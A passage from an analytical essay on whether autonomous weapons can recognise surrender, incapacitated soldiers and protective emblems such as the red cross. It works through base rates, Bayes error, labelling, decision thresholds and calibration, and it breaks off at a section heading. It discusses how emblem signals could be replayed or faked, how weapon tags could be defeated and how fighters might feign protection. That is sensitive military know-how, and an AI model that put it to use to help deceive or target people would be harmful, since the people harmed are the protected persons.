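| 0.1% | 19 | 950 | 98% |
| 1% | 190 | 950 | 83% |
| 5% | 950 | 950 | 50% |

The gesture detector can be equally accurate in all three rows. If it recognises 90 per cent of raised hands, it recognises 855 genuine signs and 855 false ones in the last row, so half of the signs it recognises are still genuine. A detector that recognised more raised hands would find more of both kinds and leave that share unchanged.

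Distrust can further reduce the share of signs that are genuine. If soldiers hear that the enemy shoots people who surrender, fewer will dare to try. Suppose only 475 of the 950 still raise their hands while the number of false signs stays at 950. Only a third of the signs would then be genuine.

An army can raise the share of apparent surrenders that are genuine by requiring something that fakers are less willing to do. Suppose that 90 per cent of the 950 soldiers genuinely surrendering obey an instruction to leave their weapons and follow a drone, but only 10 per cent of the 950 fakers do. That leaves 855 genuine surrenders and 95 false ones, so 90 per cent are genuine. Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to drones probably has this effect, because a soldier who follows the drone to Ukrainian lines becomes a prisoner even if he was faking.

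If a munition simply turns away from raised hands, soldiers could feign surrender to it without risking capture, so they might do so more often than they would with infantry. However, a false surrender to an uncrewed machine puts no approaching soldier in immediate danger, though the spared fighter may kill someone later.

### What the law asks after a sign has been abused

Someone who feigns surrender and then opens fire has committed a hostile act, so the enemy may shoot back, and a court may later try him for a war crime. His comrades do not lose their protection, because Article 41 protects each person individually. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and under Article 51(8) one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Jasutis and colleagues note that the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat is also customary law in civil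 wars. Shooting everyone who tries to surrender is therefore unlawful, even if the enemy broke the law first.

The law does allow more caution. New Zealand's military doctrine, which Jasutis and colleagues cite, lets soldiers make an enemy wait for a lull in the fighting or for more troops to arrive before they accept his surrender. Soldiers who have recently faced suicide bombers can also order people to open their jackets and lie down. Recent abuse is surely among the "circumstances" that count under Article 41. But setting conditions that nobody can meet in practice amounts to refusing to accept surrender.

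A machine could cross that line without anyone giving an unlawful order. Suppose its designers program it to spare people only when at least 90 per cent of signs like theirs are genuine. At the lowest rate of feigning in the table, it would spare everyone whose raised hands it recognised. At the highest rate, it would spare nobody, and 950 people who had clearly surrendered would lose their protection in practice. A cautious soldier can ask for more evidence, whereas setting a higher threshold only means that the machine spares fewer people.

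### Painted emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal (a red diamond-shaped frame) mark medical services and some humanitarian staff. A detector could learn to find them much as cars learn to find traffic signs. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for its own proposal. The task should be easier than recognising surrender, because the designs are fixed.

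The size of an emblem still limits how well a drone can recognise it. With the NOMAD camera 100 metres overhead, each pixel of ordinary video covers about 8.5 centimetres. A five-metre cross on a hospital roof would be almost 60 pixels wide, and a half-metre cross on an ambulance about six. A ten-centimetre cross on a medic's armband would be about one pixel wide, and the drone would have to come within about 12 metres for the cross to be ten pixels wide. Hinck and colleagues show two nearly identical British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, distinguished only by small emblems.

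Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, point out that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. They also describe how a Saudi-led coalition struck hospitals in Yemen that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, because it mistook them for military targets. In most of these cases, the coalition had chosen the target at short notice.

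Anyone with red paint can copy the emblem. This is partly deliberate, because armies needed a sign that they could reproduce quickly with whatever they had, as explained by D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers on the ICRC's digital emblem project. Software therefore cannot authenticate a red cross from a picture alone and would have to compare it with something else, such as a list of hospital locations. A computer could check such a list in the seconds before a short-notice attack, when a hurried officer might not. But the list would not cover a moving ambulance or a tent that medics put up that morning.

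Devitt and colleagues propose keeping such information up to date through Whiteflag, a messaging protocol that would let armies and aid organisations report protected sites on a shared digital ledger. The ledger could show who sent a message and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the message was true, so Devitt and colleagues would combine reports from independent sources.

### An emblem for several sensors

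By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual sign alone was no longer enough, and Additional Protocol I supplemented the painted emblem with light and radio signals, including a flashing blue light for medical aircraft. These signals are also easy to copy.

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that a weapon could detect with radar and radio as well as cameras. For a hospital, it would work as follows:

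1. The hospital continuously transmits a radar signal that contains its position and a code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site exists at that position and whether the code is authentic.
4. It sends a radio signal to a tag at the hospital and waits for the tag to answer.
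5. If the answer arrives, the weapon abandons the attack and leaves the area.

An enemy could record a hospital's signal and replay it from an ammunition depot. This simple copy would be detectable because the message would still give the hospital's position. Ambulances and medics on foot are harder to authenticate because they have no fixed position to check.

Hinck and colleagues would therefore use digital certificates, like those browsers use to check websites. A certificate is a short file in which a trusted authority vouches for the holder. Anyone who receives it can copy it, so the holder also needs a secret key. An ambulance could use its key to sign a new message every few seconds, containing the time and its position. A weapon could check the signature without knowing the key, and a recorded message would soon be out of date. The certificate alone may be too large for some devices,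 because it usually takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes and a tag without a battery holds about 1.

A valid signature would show that an authority had approved the ambulance, but not that it was carrying patients rather than mortar shells, or that nobody had stolen the transmitter. Hinck and colleagues want the authority to be able to withdraw certificates after misuse, including all those of the offending side. Withdrawing a whole side's certificates fits badly with the law, because its real hospitals would still be legally protected but weapons would no longer recognise that protection.

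An enemy could also jam the signals. If the weapon cannot reach the database, Hinck and colleagues suggest asking a human, but the same jamming might cut off contact with the human too. They describe no working prototype. Every protected site would need transmitters, and armies would have to refit or retire weapons that could not receive the signals.

### The ICRC's digital emblem

The ICRC's best-known project in this area is the digital emblem. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that it would mark computers and data belonging to hospitals and humanitarian organisations to protect them from cyberattacks, so it would not help drones recognise people such as nurses.

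The design is still a useful guide to what any authenticated emblem needs. Someone planning a cyberattack would first choose a target, then look up whether it carries a signed emblem and check the signature. *Digital Emblems*, a working draft of the requirements (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), argues that attackers will check only if they are confident that the target cannot fake protection or detect the check. The target's owner must also be able to remove the emblem without leaving a trace, because displaying it can attract an attack.

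A weapon cannot check the proposed radar emblem silently. In the fourth step, it sends a signal to the hospital, which reveals its approach. Hinck and colleagues consider early contact an advantage because it could give people up to 30 seconds' warning to leave the building. But an attacker who suspected that the emblem was false might prefer not to send the signal. Signed one-way messages would avoid this problem because the weapon would only need to receive them.

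Writers also disagree about who should vouch for the bearer. Hinck and colleagues favour a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC. D'Cunha and Vignati insist that no international body should control individual uses, just as none controls individual uses of the painted emblem. Without a central authority, an attacker would often have to trust a certificate that the enemy's own government had approved, but no single office could switch off protection for a whole country's hospitals.

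The digital emblem project is years from completion. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that the ICRC presented a prototype on 9 July 2026. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but it needs several more years of testing and refinement. States would then have to write it into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) quotes the ICRC's director-general as saying that no recognised digital emblem yet exists. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards, is due to publish a related technical report in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

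### Surrender beacons

Sparrow's idea of an electronic surrender beacon has advanced less than any of these, and no design or test of one appears to have been published. In the simplest version, a soldier would press a button, the beacon would transmit his position, and any weapon in range would turn away from him.

A certificate could show that the beacon was genuine and the message new, but not that the soldier meant to surrender. An official can inspect a hospital and vouch for it because it keeps its function for months, but nobody can vouch in advance for what a soldier will intend when he presses a button. A fighter who wanted to feign surrender could use his own beacon without forging anything.

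Authentication might still discourage abuse. If each beacon identified its holder and worked only once, a soldier who used one to set up an ambush would leave signed evidence of who he was. But his own army would have to issue the beacons, and few commanders would be eager to give their soldiers an easier way to surrender. Commanders might also use the records to punish soldiers who tried to surrender.

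Hinck and colleagues instead suggest putting a radio tag on every handheld weapon and having autonomous systems treat anyone without a tag as protected. A soldier could then gain protection by leaving his rifle behind. The system could also learn to recognise surrendering or retreating soldiers from how their tags moved, although the law does not protect a soldier who is merely retreating.

This scheme would be easy to cheat. A fighter could remove the tag or wrap it in metal, and the system would classify him as a civilian. A medic with a pistol for self-defence would look like a fighter. The scheme also requires every manufacturer to add tags and someone to fit them to all existing weapons. Hinck and colleagues doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to find, since armies have other ways of locating them, but soldiers who depend on radio silence to stay alive may disagree.

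### Should targeting software have to recognise emblems?

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the US Defense Department should require targeting software to be tested on protected emblems. The software would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that it had passed checks for the aid organisations working in the area. According to the article, the department has no specific requirement of this kind, and emblems seem to be absent from military training data or treated as background.

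Recognising emblems is arguably a feasible precaution under Article 57 and the matching customary rule. The argument is strong for large emblems on roofs and vehicles, because the designs are public and the software could use cameras the weapon already has. It is weaker for armbands, which are too small for most drone cameras to resolve.

A test limited to the three official emblems would probably not have changed the outcome of any of the incidents that the article describes. In Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, strikes killed people after they or their companions had loaded water jugs into cars, and the article mentions no emblem on either car. The aid convoy that Israel struck in Gaza in April 2024 was visibly marked, but World Central Kitchen, which owned it, uses its own logo. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most medical aid groups also use their own logos, and that customary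 law protects their hospitals and medical staff if an attacker can reasonably understand what the logo means. Software would therefore have to recognise a different set of logos in each war.

*Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) extends the argument from emblems to surrender. Nardacci, who runs an advocacy group on the subject, argues that leaving out an achievable way to recognise surrender deserves legal scrutiny, but does not claim that the law requires any particular design. There is no published test of surrender recognition, so nobody can yet show that it is achievable.

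Misuse is the most serious objection to a strict rule. Faking a signal that automatically stops every autonomous weapon could protect a whole army, whereas a red cross that deceives one pilot saves only one truck. Hinck and colleagues warn that this would increase the temptation to cheat, and that even a pause for human review could give defenders time to destroy the weapon. Operators might also never learn why their drone turned away, and so could not report the abuse.

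Just Security replies that an enemy's crimes do not remove the duty to protect civilians. This is correct but does not solve the practical problem. A partial solution is to program the system not to attack on its own when it detects an emblem, but to save the picture and send it to a human. The human could look for other evidence, such as rockets leaving a hospital courtyard, and give the warning that the law requires before an attack on a misused medical unit. A munition without a radio link would have to turn away whenever it detected an emblem, and its users would have to accept losing some lawful targets.

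The fear of revealing a unit's position applies mainly to emblems that transmit signals. A medic's radio signal could lead the enemy to nearby soldiers, so Hinck and colleagues would give mobile units only short-range tags or visual emblems. Software that recognises painted emblems requires no new signal, but an army that wanted to kill medics could use it to find them.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that marking people and vehicles visibly has generally helped protect them. When states adopted the red cross in 1864, he said, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but the opposite happened. That history is encouraging where armies want to obey the law, but a medic whose enemy does not want to obey it may be safer if he can take the emblem off.

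Most protected people, such as farmers, children and unconscious soldiers, carry no emblem for this software to find. If engineers trained a model on marked ambulances as "protected" and everyone else as "other", it could learn to treat a missing emblem as a sign that an attack was allowed. That would conflict with Article 50's presumption of civilian status. Software should therefore treat an emblem as a reason to spare someone but give no weight to its absence. Otherwise an ambulance could become a target because its transmitter's battery died or mud covered its red cross.

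## Are surrender and hors de combat status learnable at all?

A red cross has a fixed design, so engineers can specify what a model should learn to find, but surrender and incapacity have no fixed appearance. The poor results so far might only mean that engineers need better cameras and more data, but part of the task may be impossible for any model.

### What a model needs in order to learn

In supervised learning, engineers give a model many examples, each with the right answer attached as a label. The model adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers mostly match the labels. The engineers then hope that it will also be right about cases it has never met, which is a reasonable hope under four conditions:

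1. The right answer depends on something in the data that the model receives.
2. The labels are trustworthy.
3. There are enough examples, including rare and awkward ones.
4. The cases in use resemble the cases in training.

Telling cats from dogs meets all four conditions. A photograph normally shows the difference, people agree on the answer, pictures are plentiful, and cats do not change their appearance in response to a detector. Surrender and incapacity fully meet none of the conditions, though surrender comes closer on most of them.

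### Bodies that look the same

Suppose a drone films 100 soldiers lying motionless, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes one from another. Seventy are helpless and 30 are hiding. A classifier that labels them all "helpless" is wrong about 30 of them, and one that labels them all "hiding" is wrong about 70. If it guesses at random and labels a share q of them "helpless", it will be wrong about 30q + 70(1 − q) soldiers on average, which is never less than 30. No classifier can do better on average using these pictures alone, because they contain nothing that separates the helpless soldiers from those who are hiding.

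Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from given data the Bayes error. Let p be the probability that a person is protected, given everything the sensors have recorded about him. The best guess is "protected" if p is above one half and "not protected" if it is below. That guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and the Bayes error is the average over everyone the system observes:

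Bayes error = expected value of min(p, 1 − p)

The table applies this to 1,000 enemy soldiers after a failed assault. All the numbers are invented.

| What the camera shows | Soldiers | Protected | p | Errors of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with a rifle | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Crawling with a rifle in reach | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Lying still | 300 | 210 | 70% | 90 |
| Standing with raised hands and no rifle | 100 | 95 | 95% | 5 |
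| Everyone | 1,000 | 327 | | 117 |

The Bayes error here, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve with this kind of picture, is 11.7 per cent, and more than three quarters of it comes from the people lying still. Even a larger model trained on more pictures of the same kind could not be right more than 88.3 per cent of the time.

A different sensor could lower this minimum error. If the drone calls out to the 100 motionless soldiers and 15 of the 30 who are hiding react, only 85 still look alike. The best guess is then wrong about 15 people instead of 30. A recording of the explosion that knocked a man down, or a camera close enough to show his breathing, would also lower the minimum. A fast munition that has no time for any of this would still have the higher error.

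In practice, nobody can measure the Bayes error directly. The best classifier's error rate only gives an upper limit, because a better model might use a difference that earlier models missed. Perhaps unconscious men hold their necks or hands differently from men who are hiding. To find out, researchers would need pictures of many motionless soldiers whose true condition is known, and no such collection appears to be public.

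Surrender should have a lower Bayes error at close range, because a surrendering soldier is trying to look different from one who is fighting. The ICRC warns in an October 2025 position paper that the difference may still disappear in the data. A soldier who puts down his weapon and raises his hands could look much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. This is a serious problem for a system that judges single frames. A few more seconds of video would usually distinguish the two soldiers, if the system has time to record it and enough pixels to show their arms.

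### Who supplies the right answer?

Unconsciousness is a medical condition, so to label a filmed soldier "unconscious" reliably, someone has to examine him soon after the footage is taken. A medic who reaches him an hour later can only assess his condition at that point. If a second strike kills him first, it may be impossible to establish whether he was conscious when it hit. The labelled examples would therefore come mostly from soldiers who lived long enough to be examined, and they may have looked different on camera from those who did not.

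Labels for surrender are easier to produce. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a panel of lawyers could judge from a recording whether a person had done so, without knowing what the person was thinking. The army could film the same scene from nearby and from a drone, have the lawyers label the close recording, and use those labels to train the model on the drone recording. The method works less well for motionless people, since even a close recording may not show whether they are conscious.

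The lawyers would not always agree, because states disagree about signs such as the white flag. According to the ICRC's position paper, France and some other states regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and others regard it as a request to talk. A model trained on French labels would therefore classify some people as protected when a model trained on Canadian labels might not.

No published study appears to measure how often military lawyers agree about the status of people in the same footage. A useful study would have to report more than the overall rate of agreement. Suppose two lawyers each watch the same 1,000 clips and each mark 50 as surrender, but only 25 of these are the same clips. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither marked, so their overall agreement is 95 per cent, but they agree on only a third of the 75 clips that at least one of them marked.

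When lawyers disagree about whether a clip shows a surrender, engineers often choose the label by majority vote, which removes the disagreement from the training data. They could instead train the model to predict what share of lawyers would call the clip a surrender. But if 70 per cent of lawyers say that a white flag means surrender, it does not follow that 70 per cent of the people who wave one are protected. The lawyers may agree about what the person in the clip did and disagree only about the law, in which case more footage would not resolve the disagreement. A cautious army would spare the person whether the lawyers disagreed about the facts or the law.

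Article 41's reference to what an attacker should recognise "in the circumstances" also creates a problem. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2025) argues that these circumstances include what the attacker can perceive. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream and look straight at him. A pilot flying fast overhead can do neither and, on Wood's account, does not have to recognise the same wounds. Wood relies on the "Rendulic Rule", a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time.

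This standard is sensible for judging people but circular for labelling training data. If annotators mark a soldier as protected only when the drone's own camera shows his wounds, everyone whose wounds it misses gets the label "lawful target". A system that detects almost no wounds could then score 100 per cent. To find out what a system misses, testers need labels that record the person's actual condition, and a separate judgement of whether the attacker should have recognised it.

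An army might save money by labelling soldiers according to what happened to them afterwards, counting anyone taken captive as having surrendered. But some captives never surrendered, because enemy troops overpowered them. Other soldiers surrendered clearly and were killed because nobody recognised it. If the army's records list them as fighters killed in action, a model trained on those records will also fail to recognise surrenders like theirs.

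Footage of actors can be labelled reliably because the director knows what each actor is supposed to be doing. Acting is also a better substitute for surrender than for a wound, because a real surrender is partly a performance for the enemy. But acted surrenders are a poor guide to what a terrified man does when he can use only one arm and does not know where the camera is.

### Are there enough examples?

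Ukraine reported roughly 100 surrenders to drones for the winter of 2026. Suppose an army had good recordings of 100 such surrenders, trained a model on 80 and tested it on the other 20. Even if the model recognised all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Most of the recordings would probably also show men whom an operator was already guiding, and few would show someone who dropped his rifle two seconds before the drone arrived.

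The ICRC argues more generally that a weapon's pre-programmed description of its targets cannot cover "the infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in armed conflict. But variety alone doesn't make something unlearnable. A model can recognise cats in endless poses because each new cat resembles ones it has seen. Variety is more dangerous when a small change reverses the right answer, as it does between raising the hands and throwing a grenade. A training set needs many such near-identical pairs, which are among the hardest examples to collect.

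Vision-language models have already learned from films and news pictures what surrender tends to look like, so they may need fewer purpose-made examples and less training time. Testing them would still require recordings of real people whose status someone has established.

### When protection depends on the attacker

Whether someone is hors de combat may also depend on facts about the attacker, which a picture of the enemy does not contain. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) starts from the part of Article 41 that protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". It also relies on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which treats a defenceless enemy as hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms.

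Umbrello and Wood's main example is set in the 1991 Gulf War. A tank brigade, far from any other troops, meets a platoon of Iraqi soldiers who have rifles but no weapon that could damage a tank and no radio to call for help. The Iraqis are healthy and have not surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood argue that they are still hors de combat because nothing they do can affect the tanks. If the tanks were escorting infantry, the same Iraqis would be lawful targets, because their rifles could kill the infantry.

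The same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. If an armed Reaper drone on its way to strike an insurgent leader passes over a company of fighters who cannot harm it, it should arguably treat them as hors de combat. But it may attack the same fighters if it is escorting American commandos to the target by road. Umbrello and Wood conclude that each type of weapon will probably need its own standard, and that commanders must be able to change the settings as the situation changes. For example, they think many more people would count as hors de combat in a city that an army already holds than in one it is still trying to take.

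This reading would protect many soldiers whom armies now consider lawful targets. Umbrello and Wood accept that an army may bomb a military train far behind the front, although its passengers cannot harm anyone at that moment, and concede that they have no direct answer to this objection. They claim only that the Iraqis' status depends on what both sides can do, not that the Iraqis must count as hors de combat.

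By 2025, Wood was arguing against the broader reading. In a footnote to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he calls the commentary's position on defenceless enemies "arguably incorrect". He writes that an unarmed man can still kill and an outgunned one still chooses whether to go on fighting, so only detention or incapacity makes an enemy truly defenceless. This view is closer to how armies fight, since aircraft regularly attack troops who cannot shoot back. Wood might have given the Iraqi platoon opposite labels if he had labelled it for a training set in both years.

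If the broader reading is right, a model that receives only the picture cannot learn the category. If infantry accompany the tanks in half of the encounters, for example, identical pictures of the platoon would need the label "protected" half the time, and the Bayes error would be 50 per cent. The solution is to give the system the missing facts. An army knows whether its own tanks have infantry with them far better than it knows anything about the enemy, and engineers could write the legal consequence into the software as a rule. The model would then only have to identify the enemy's weapons.

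The enemy's side of the comparison is harder to assess. Umbrello and Wood's argument works only if the tank crews are relatively certain that the Iraqis have no effective weapon or radio out of sight, and a camera cannot rule out a missile launcher behind the next dune.

### When soldiers learn the rule

Soldiers can change their behaviour once they know what a detector responds to. Of the 100 motionless men in the earlier example, 70 are helpless. If munitions spare anyone lying still, 200 more fighters may start to lie down whenever they hear a drone. The group then contains 230 men who are hiding and 70 who are helpless, so p falls from 70 to 23 per cent. If engineers retrain the classifier on the new data to make as few errors as possible, it will switch its label for every motionless body from "helpless" to "hiding", and the 70 helpless men would lose their protection.

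People can also adapt in ways that help a machine recognise them. If soldiers know that a drone responds to both arms held high and an empty space around them, those who want to surrender will do that. Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to drones already works this way, and wide publicity could make a difficult recognition task much easier. Publicity would not help an unconscious man, because he cannot follow a procedure.

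### Judgement or a public sign?

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether these difficulties are technical. The ICRC argues that whether a person is protected depends on assessments of status, conduct, intent and causality "which cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values". It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own profit, but loses it for as long as he is helping the enemy. The ICRC concludes that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a force could use autonomous weapons against people without a significant risk of violating the law.

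*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, argues that software follows a rule algorithmically, whereas soldiers always have to interpret a military rule in a specific situation.

These arguments are stronger against hand-written software than against models that learn from examples. Models can recognise cats even though nobody can write a formula for one. To show that a category is unlearnable, a critic must also show that the data lack the deciding facts or that competent people cannot agree on the labels. The thief's purpose is one such missing fact, but nearly all the facts that matter are visible when a soldier throws down his rifle in plain view and raises his hands.

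In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), the lawyer Elliot Winter accepted that machines might already surpass humans at observation and recognition. But he argued that they remained far behind in judgement, and that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would therefore be unlawful. Machines have advanced greatly since then, so his assessment of the technology needs to be tested again.

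Winter still recommends caution. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), he calls for humans to supervise a weapon throughout its operation and be able to intervene. The weakness he stresses is bias, such as a system that associates all men of military age with combatants. Engineers can measure bias and perhaps reduce it, but no agreed test would show that a machine had acquired judgement.

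Wood, who offers the most direct reply to the critics, argues that they misread the law when they say that a weapon must work out what a surrendering soldier is thinking. Article 41 requires the soldier to express his intention clearly, so he is responsible for using a sign that others understand. A model can in principle learn such signs, as soldiers can. Robert Sparrow, by contrast, thinks that a robot must recognise several layers of intention behind the gesture.

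Wood's legal argument is persuasive, but his engineering evidence is much weaker. He writes that machines can reliably recognise the signs of surrender and that some weapons already do. In the supporting footnote, he says only that certain South Korean sentry guns "are claimed" to recognise several signs, citing two articles from 2015 and giving no miss rate. Those guns can also call out a warning and demand surrender, which gives people a reason to make the sign and tells them where to face, whereas a drone that arrives without warning does neither.

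The word "clearly" also leaves open to whom the sign must be clear. If the standard is what a reasonable person nearby would recognise, the drone's poor view does not excuse the attack. If it is what the drone's sensors can show, an army could reduce its obligations by buying worse cameras. The ICRC's position would partly prevent this. It argues that an army using weapons that cannot recognise people who are surrendering or defenceless may, depending on how it uses them, break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The risk is greatest when the army uses them in swarms or otherwise on a large scale.

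### Which cases have to be clear?

One compromise is to let a system act only on clear cases and abstain from the rest. A weapon does this only if it attacks just those people who are clearly still fighting, and so spares anyone whose gesture is doubtful. If it instead spares only people who are clearly surrendering, it will attack the doubtful cases.

Wood accepts something close to this for incapacitated soldiers. He writes that an attacker must either be able to recognise them or operate under limits that prevent an attack unless the enemy is clearly not incapacitated. He also mentions using a weapon for only one strike, so that it cannot go on to kill people it has wounded. This removes one common way for a weapon to encounter a helpless person, but the target may still have been wounded earlier by someone else.

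Article 41 helps the cautious design, because protection ends when a person commits a hostile act. A soldier who is firing at the drone's own side cannot be unconscious, and any surrender he offered no longer protects him. The system has to recognise that he is firing, but it does not have to diagnose his wounds or interpret his posture. Firing is visible, although a camera may still confuse him with the man beside him. The drawback, which Sparrow noted for weapons that attack only people who are firing, is that soldiers can avoid attack by holding their fire.

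### How sure must the system be?

The best guess behind the Bayes error treats all mistakes as equally bad. Few people would consider killing a helpless man no worse than letting a fighter go. Suppose that wrongly attacking is c times as bad as wrongly sparing, and count the harm of one wrongful sparing as 1. If the system attacks someone who has a probability p of being protected, the expected harm is c × p. If it spares him, the expected harm is 1 − p, the probability that he was a lawful target. Attacking does less expected harm only if

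c × p < 1 − p

which rearranges to

p < 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If wrongly attacking is 99 times as bad, the system may attack only when p is below 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent, and otherwise abstains. The limit is 10 per cent if wrongly attacking is 9 times as bad, and 0.1 per cent if it is 999 times as bad. A value below the limit does not make the attack lawful, because there may be civilians close by or some other reason not to attack.

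The next table shows three rules applied to the 1,000 invented soldiers. Each protected person attacked counts as 99 units of harm, and each lawful target spared counts as 1.

| Rule | Protected people attacked | Lawful targets spared | Classification errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess: attack if p is below 50% | 22 | 95 | 117 | 2,273 |
| Abstention rule: attack if p is below 1% | 2 | 275 | 277 | 473 |
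| Never attack | 0 | 673 | 673 | 673 |

The abstention rule attacks 2 protected people, compared with 22 for the best guess, because it attacks only the men running with rifles and spares everyone who is crawling, lying still or standing with raised hands. It would still rank lower on accuracy, with 72.3 per cent against 88.3, because it makes more than twice as many errors. If c were 999, the rule would spare the running men too, because their p of 0.5 per cent would be above the threshold of 0.1 per cent.

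The rule also protects helpless people better when fighters pretend to be helpless. With a limit of 1 per cent, 70 helpless men would keep their protection until more than 6,930 fighters lay down beside them. But this would give the enemy an easy way to avoid attack, so commanders would want to lower c.

No treaty gives a value for c. Devitt and colleagues don't give one either, but they argue that decision-makers in war may act once the evidence reaches a certain threshold and the perceived risk of inaction exceeds that of action, and that higher humanitarian risk demands stronger evidence. So c cannot be the same everywhere. Sparing a rifleman who is about to shoot into a crowd does far more harm than sparing one who is walking back to his bunker. Before the weapon is launched, someone has to decide how much this difference should affect c, and a learning algorithm cannot make that moral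 choice from pictures.

Anyone who believes that a helpless man has a right not to be attacked, which no number of spared fighters can outweigh, would have to set c so high that the system never attacked when there was any doubt. An army that refuses to choose a value for c still sets one implicitly, because a system that attacks whenever p is below some limit t behaves as though c were (1 − t) ÷ t. If an army's software attacks at any p below 20 per cent, the army is treating a wrongful killing as only four times as bad as a missed opportunity, whether or not anybody intended that. An inspector could calculate this figure from the software's settings and ask the army to defend it.

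### Can anyone trust a probability of 1 per cent?

The rule works only if the system's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 1 per cent of the people given a 1 per cent probability of being protected really are protected. A model can rank people in the right order and still be badly calibrated. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to people in a group where 5 per cent are protected, the system will attack people it should have spared under the rule.

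Checking such small probabilities takes many test cases. If testers examine people for whom the system would permit an attack and find none who was protected, they need about 300 independent cases to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of protected people among them is below 1 per cent. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000. If they find a protected person, they need more. The error rate of the labels must also be below the limit. If annotators mislabel 2 per cent of protected people as fighters, or of fighters as protected, the test may not show whether the system meets a 1 per cent limit.

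Distribution shift can then make a system that was accurate in trials inaccurate in use. Suppose that 5 per cent of soldiers in the trials were surrendering, and that the system correctly gives a man with a certain appearance a 0.5 per cent probability of surrendering. Later an enemy unit collapses and 30 per cent of its soldiers try to surrender. The overall odds of surrender have risen about eightfold, from 5:95 to 30:70. If surrendering and non-surrendering soldiers each look as they did in the trials, the odds for this man also rise eightfold. His true probability of surrendering is now about 3.9 per cent, but the system still gives him 0.5 per cent and permits the attack.

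A commander who knew the new share could correct for it with the same arithmetic. But the share may change within minutes, because one man who surrenders safely encourages others nearby to try. The system's probabilities would therefore be most misleading when the most people depended on them.

Changes in appearance are harder to correct. If soldiers adopt a new sign of surrender, or winter clothing hides their hands, no simple formula converts the old probabilities into new ones. Engineers can add a program that flags anything unlike the training data and makes the system abstain. It would probably flag a snowstorm, but it might miss a man who looks ordinary apart from one unfamiliar gesture.

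### One person or the whole mission?

Even with perfect probabilities, it matters whether the limit applies to each person or to the whole mission. The ICRC considers each strike a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, so that person must ensure beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike, and a person's status can change within seconds.

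Wood treats the human decision to deploy the weapon as the attack, and everything that follows as the execution of a process. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city with five to ten civilian workers inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers and, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, perhaps three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too, and that choosing the bomb would normally be illegal because it does more harm.

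That is a good argument for preferring the drone to the bomb, but a weaker one for judging the drone only by its average. Suppose a drone meets 99 soldiers who are certainly lawful targets and one man with a 50 per cent chance of being protected. The average p is 0.5 per cent, so the drone could attack all 100 if a 1 per cent limit applied to the mission as a whole. If the limit applies to each person, the drone must spare the last man. A bomb cannot treat him differently from the others, but the drone has already calculated his probability separately. Article 57 requires an attacker to stop once it becomes apparent that a target is protected. A 50 per cent chance may not make that apparent, but it is a strong reason to look again before firing.

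## Do human soldiers do better, and does machine advice help them?

A soldier who looks again before firing may still be wrong. An honest mistake is not always a violation, because the legal test is what a reasonable attacker would have recognised from the information available. Since soldiers also make mistakes, a machine that sometimes errs could still be an improvement on the soldier it replaces.

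Article 57 also requires attackers to choose weapons and methods with the aim of keeping civilian harm as low as feasible. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA, 2018), an American research organisation, proposes that states compare how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution. The comparison requires an error rate for human soldiers, which is hard to find.

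### What the records of civilian harm show

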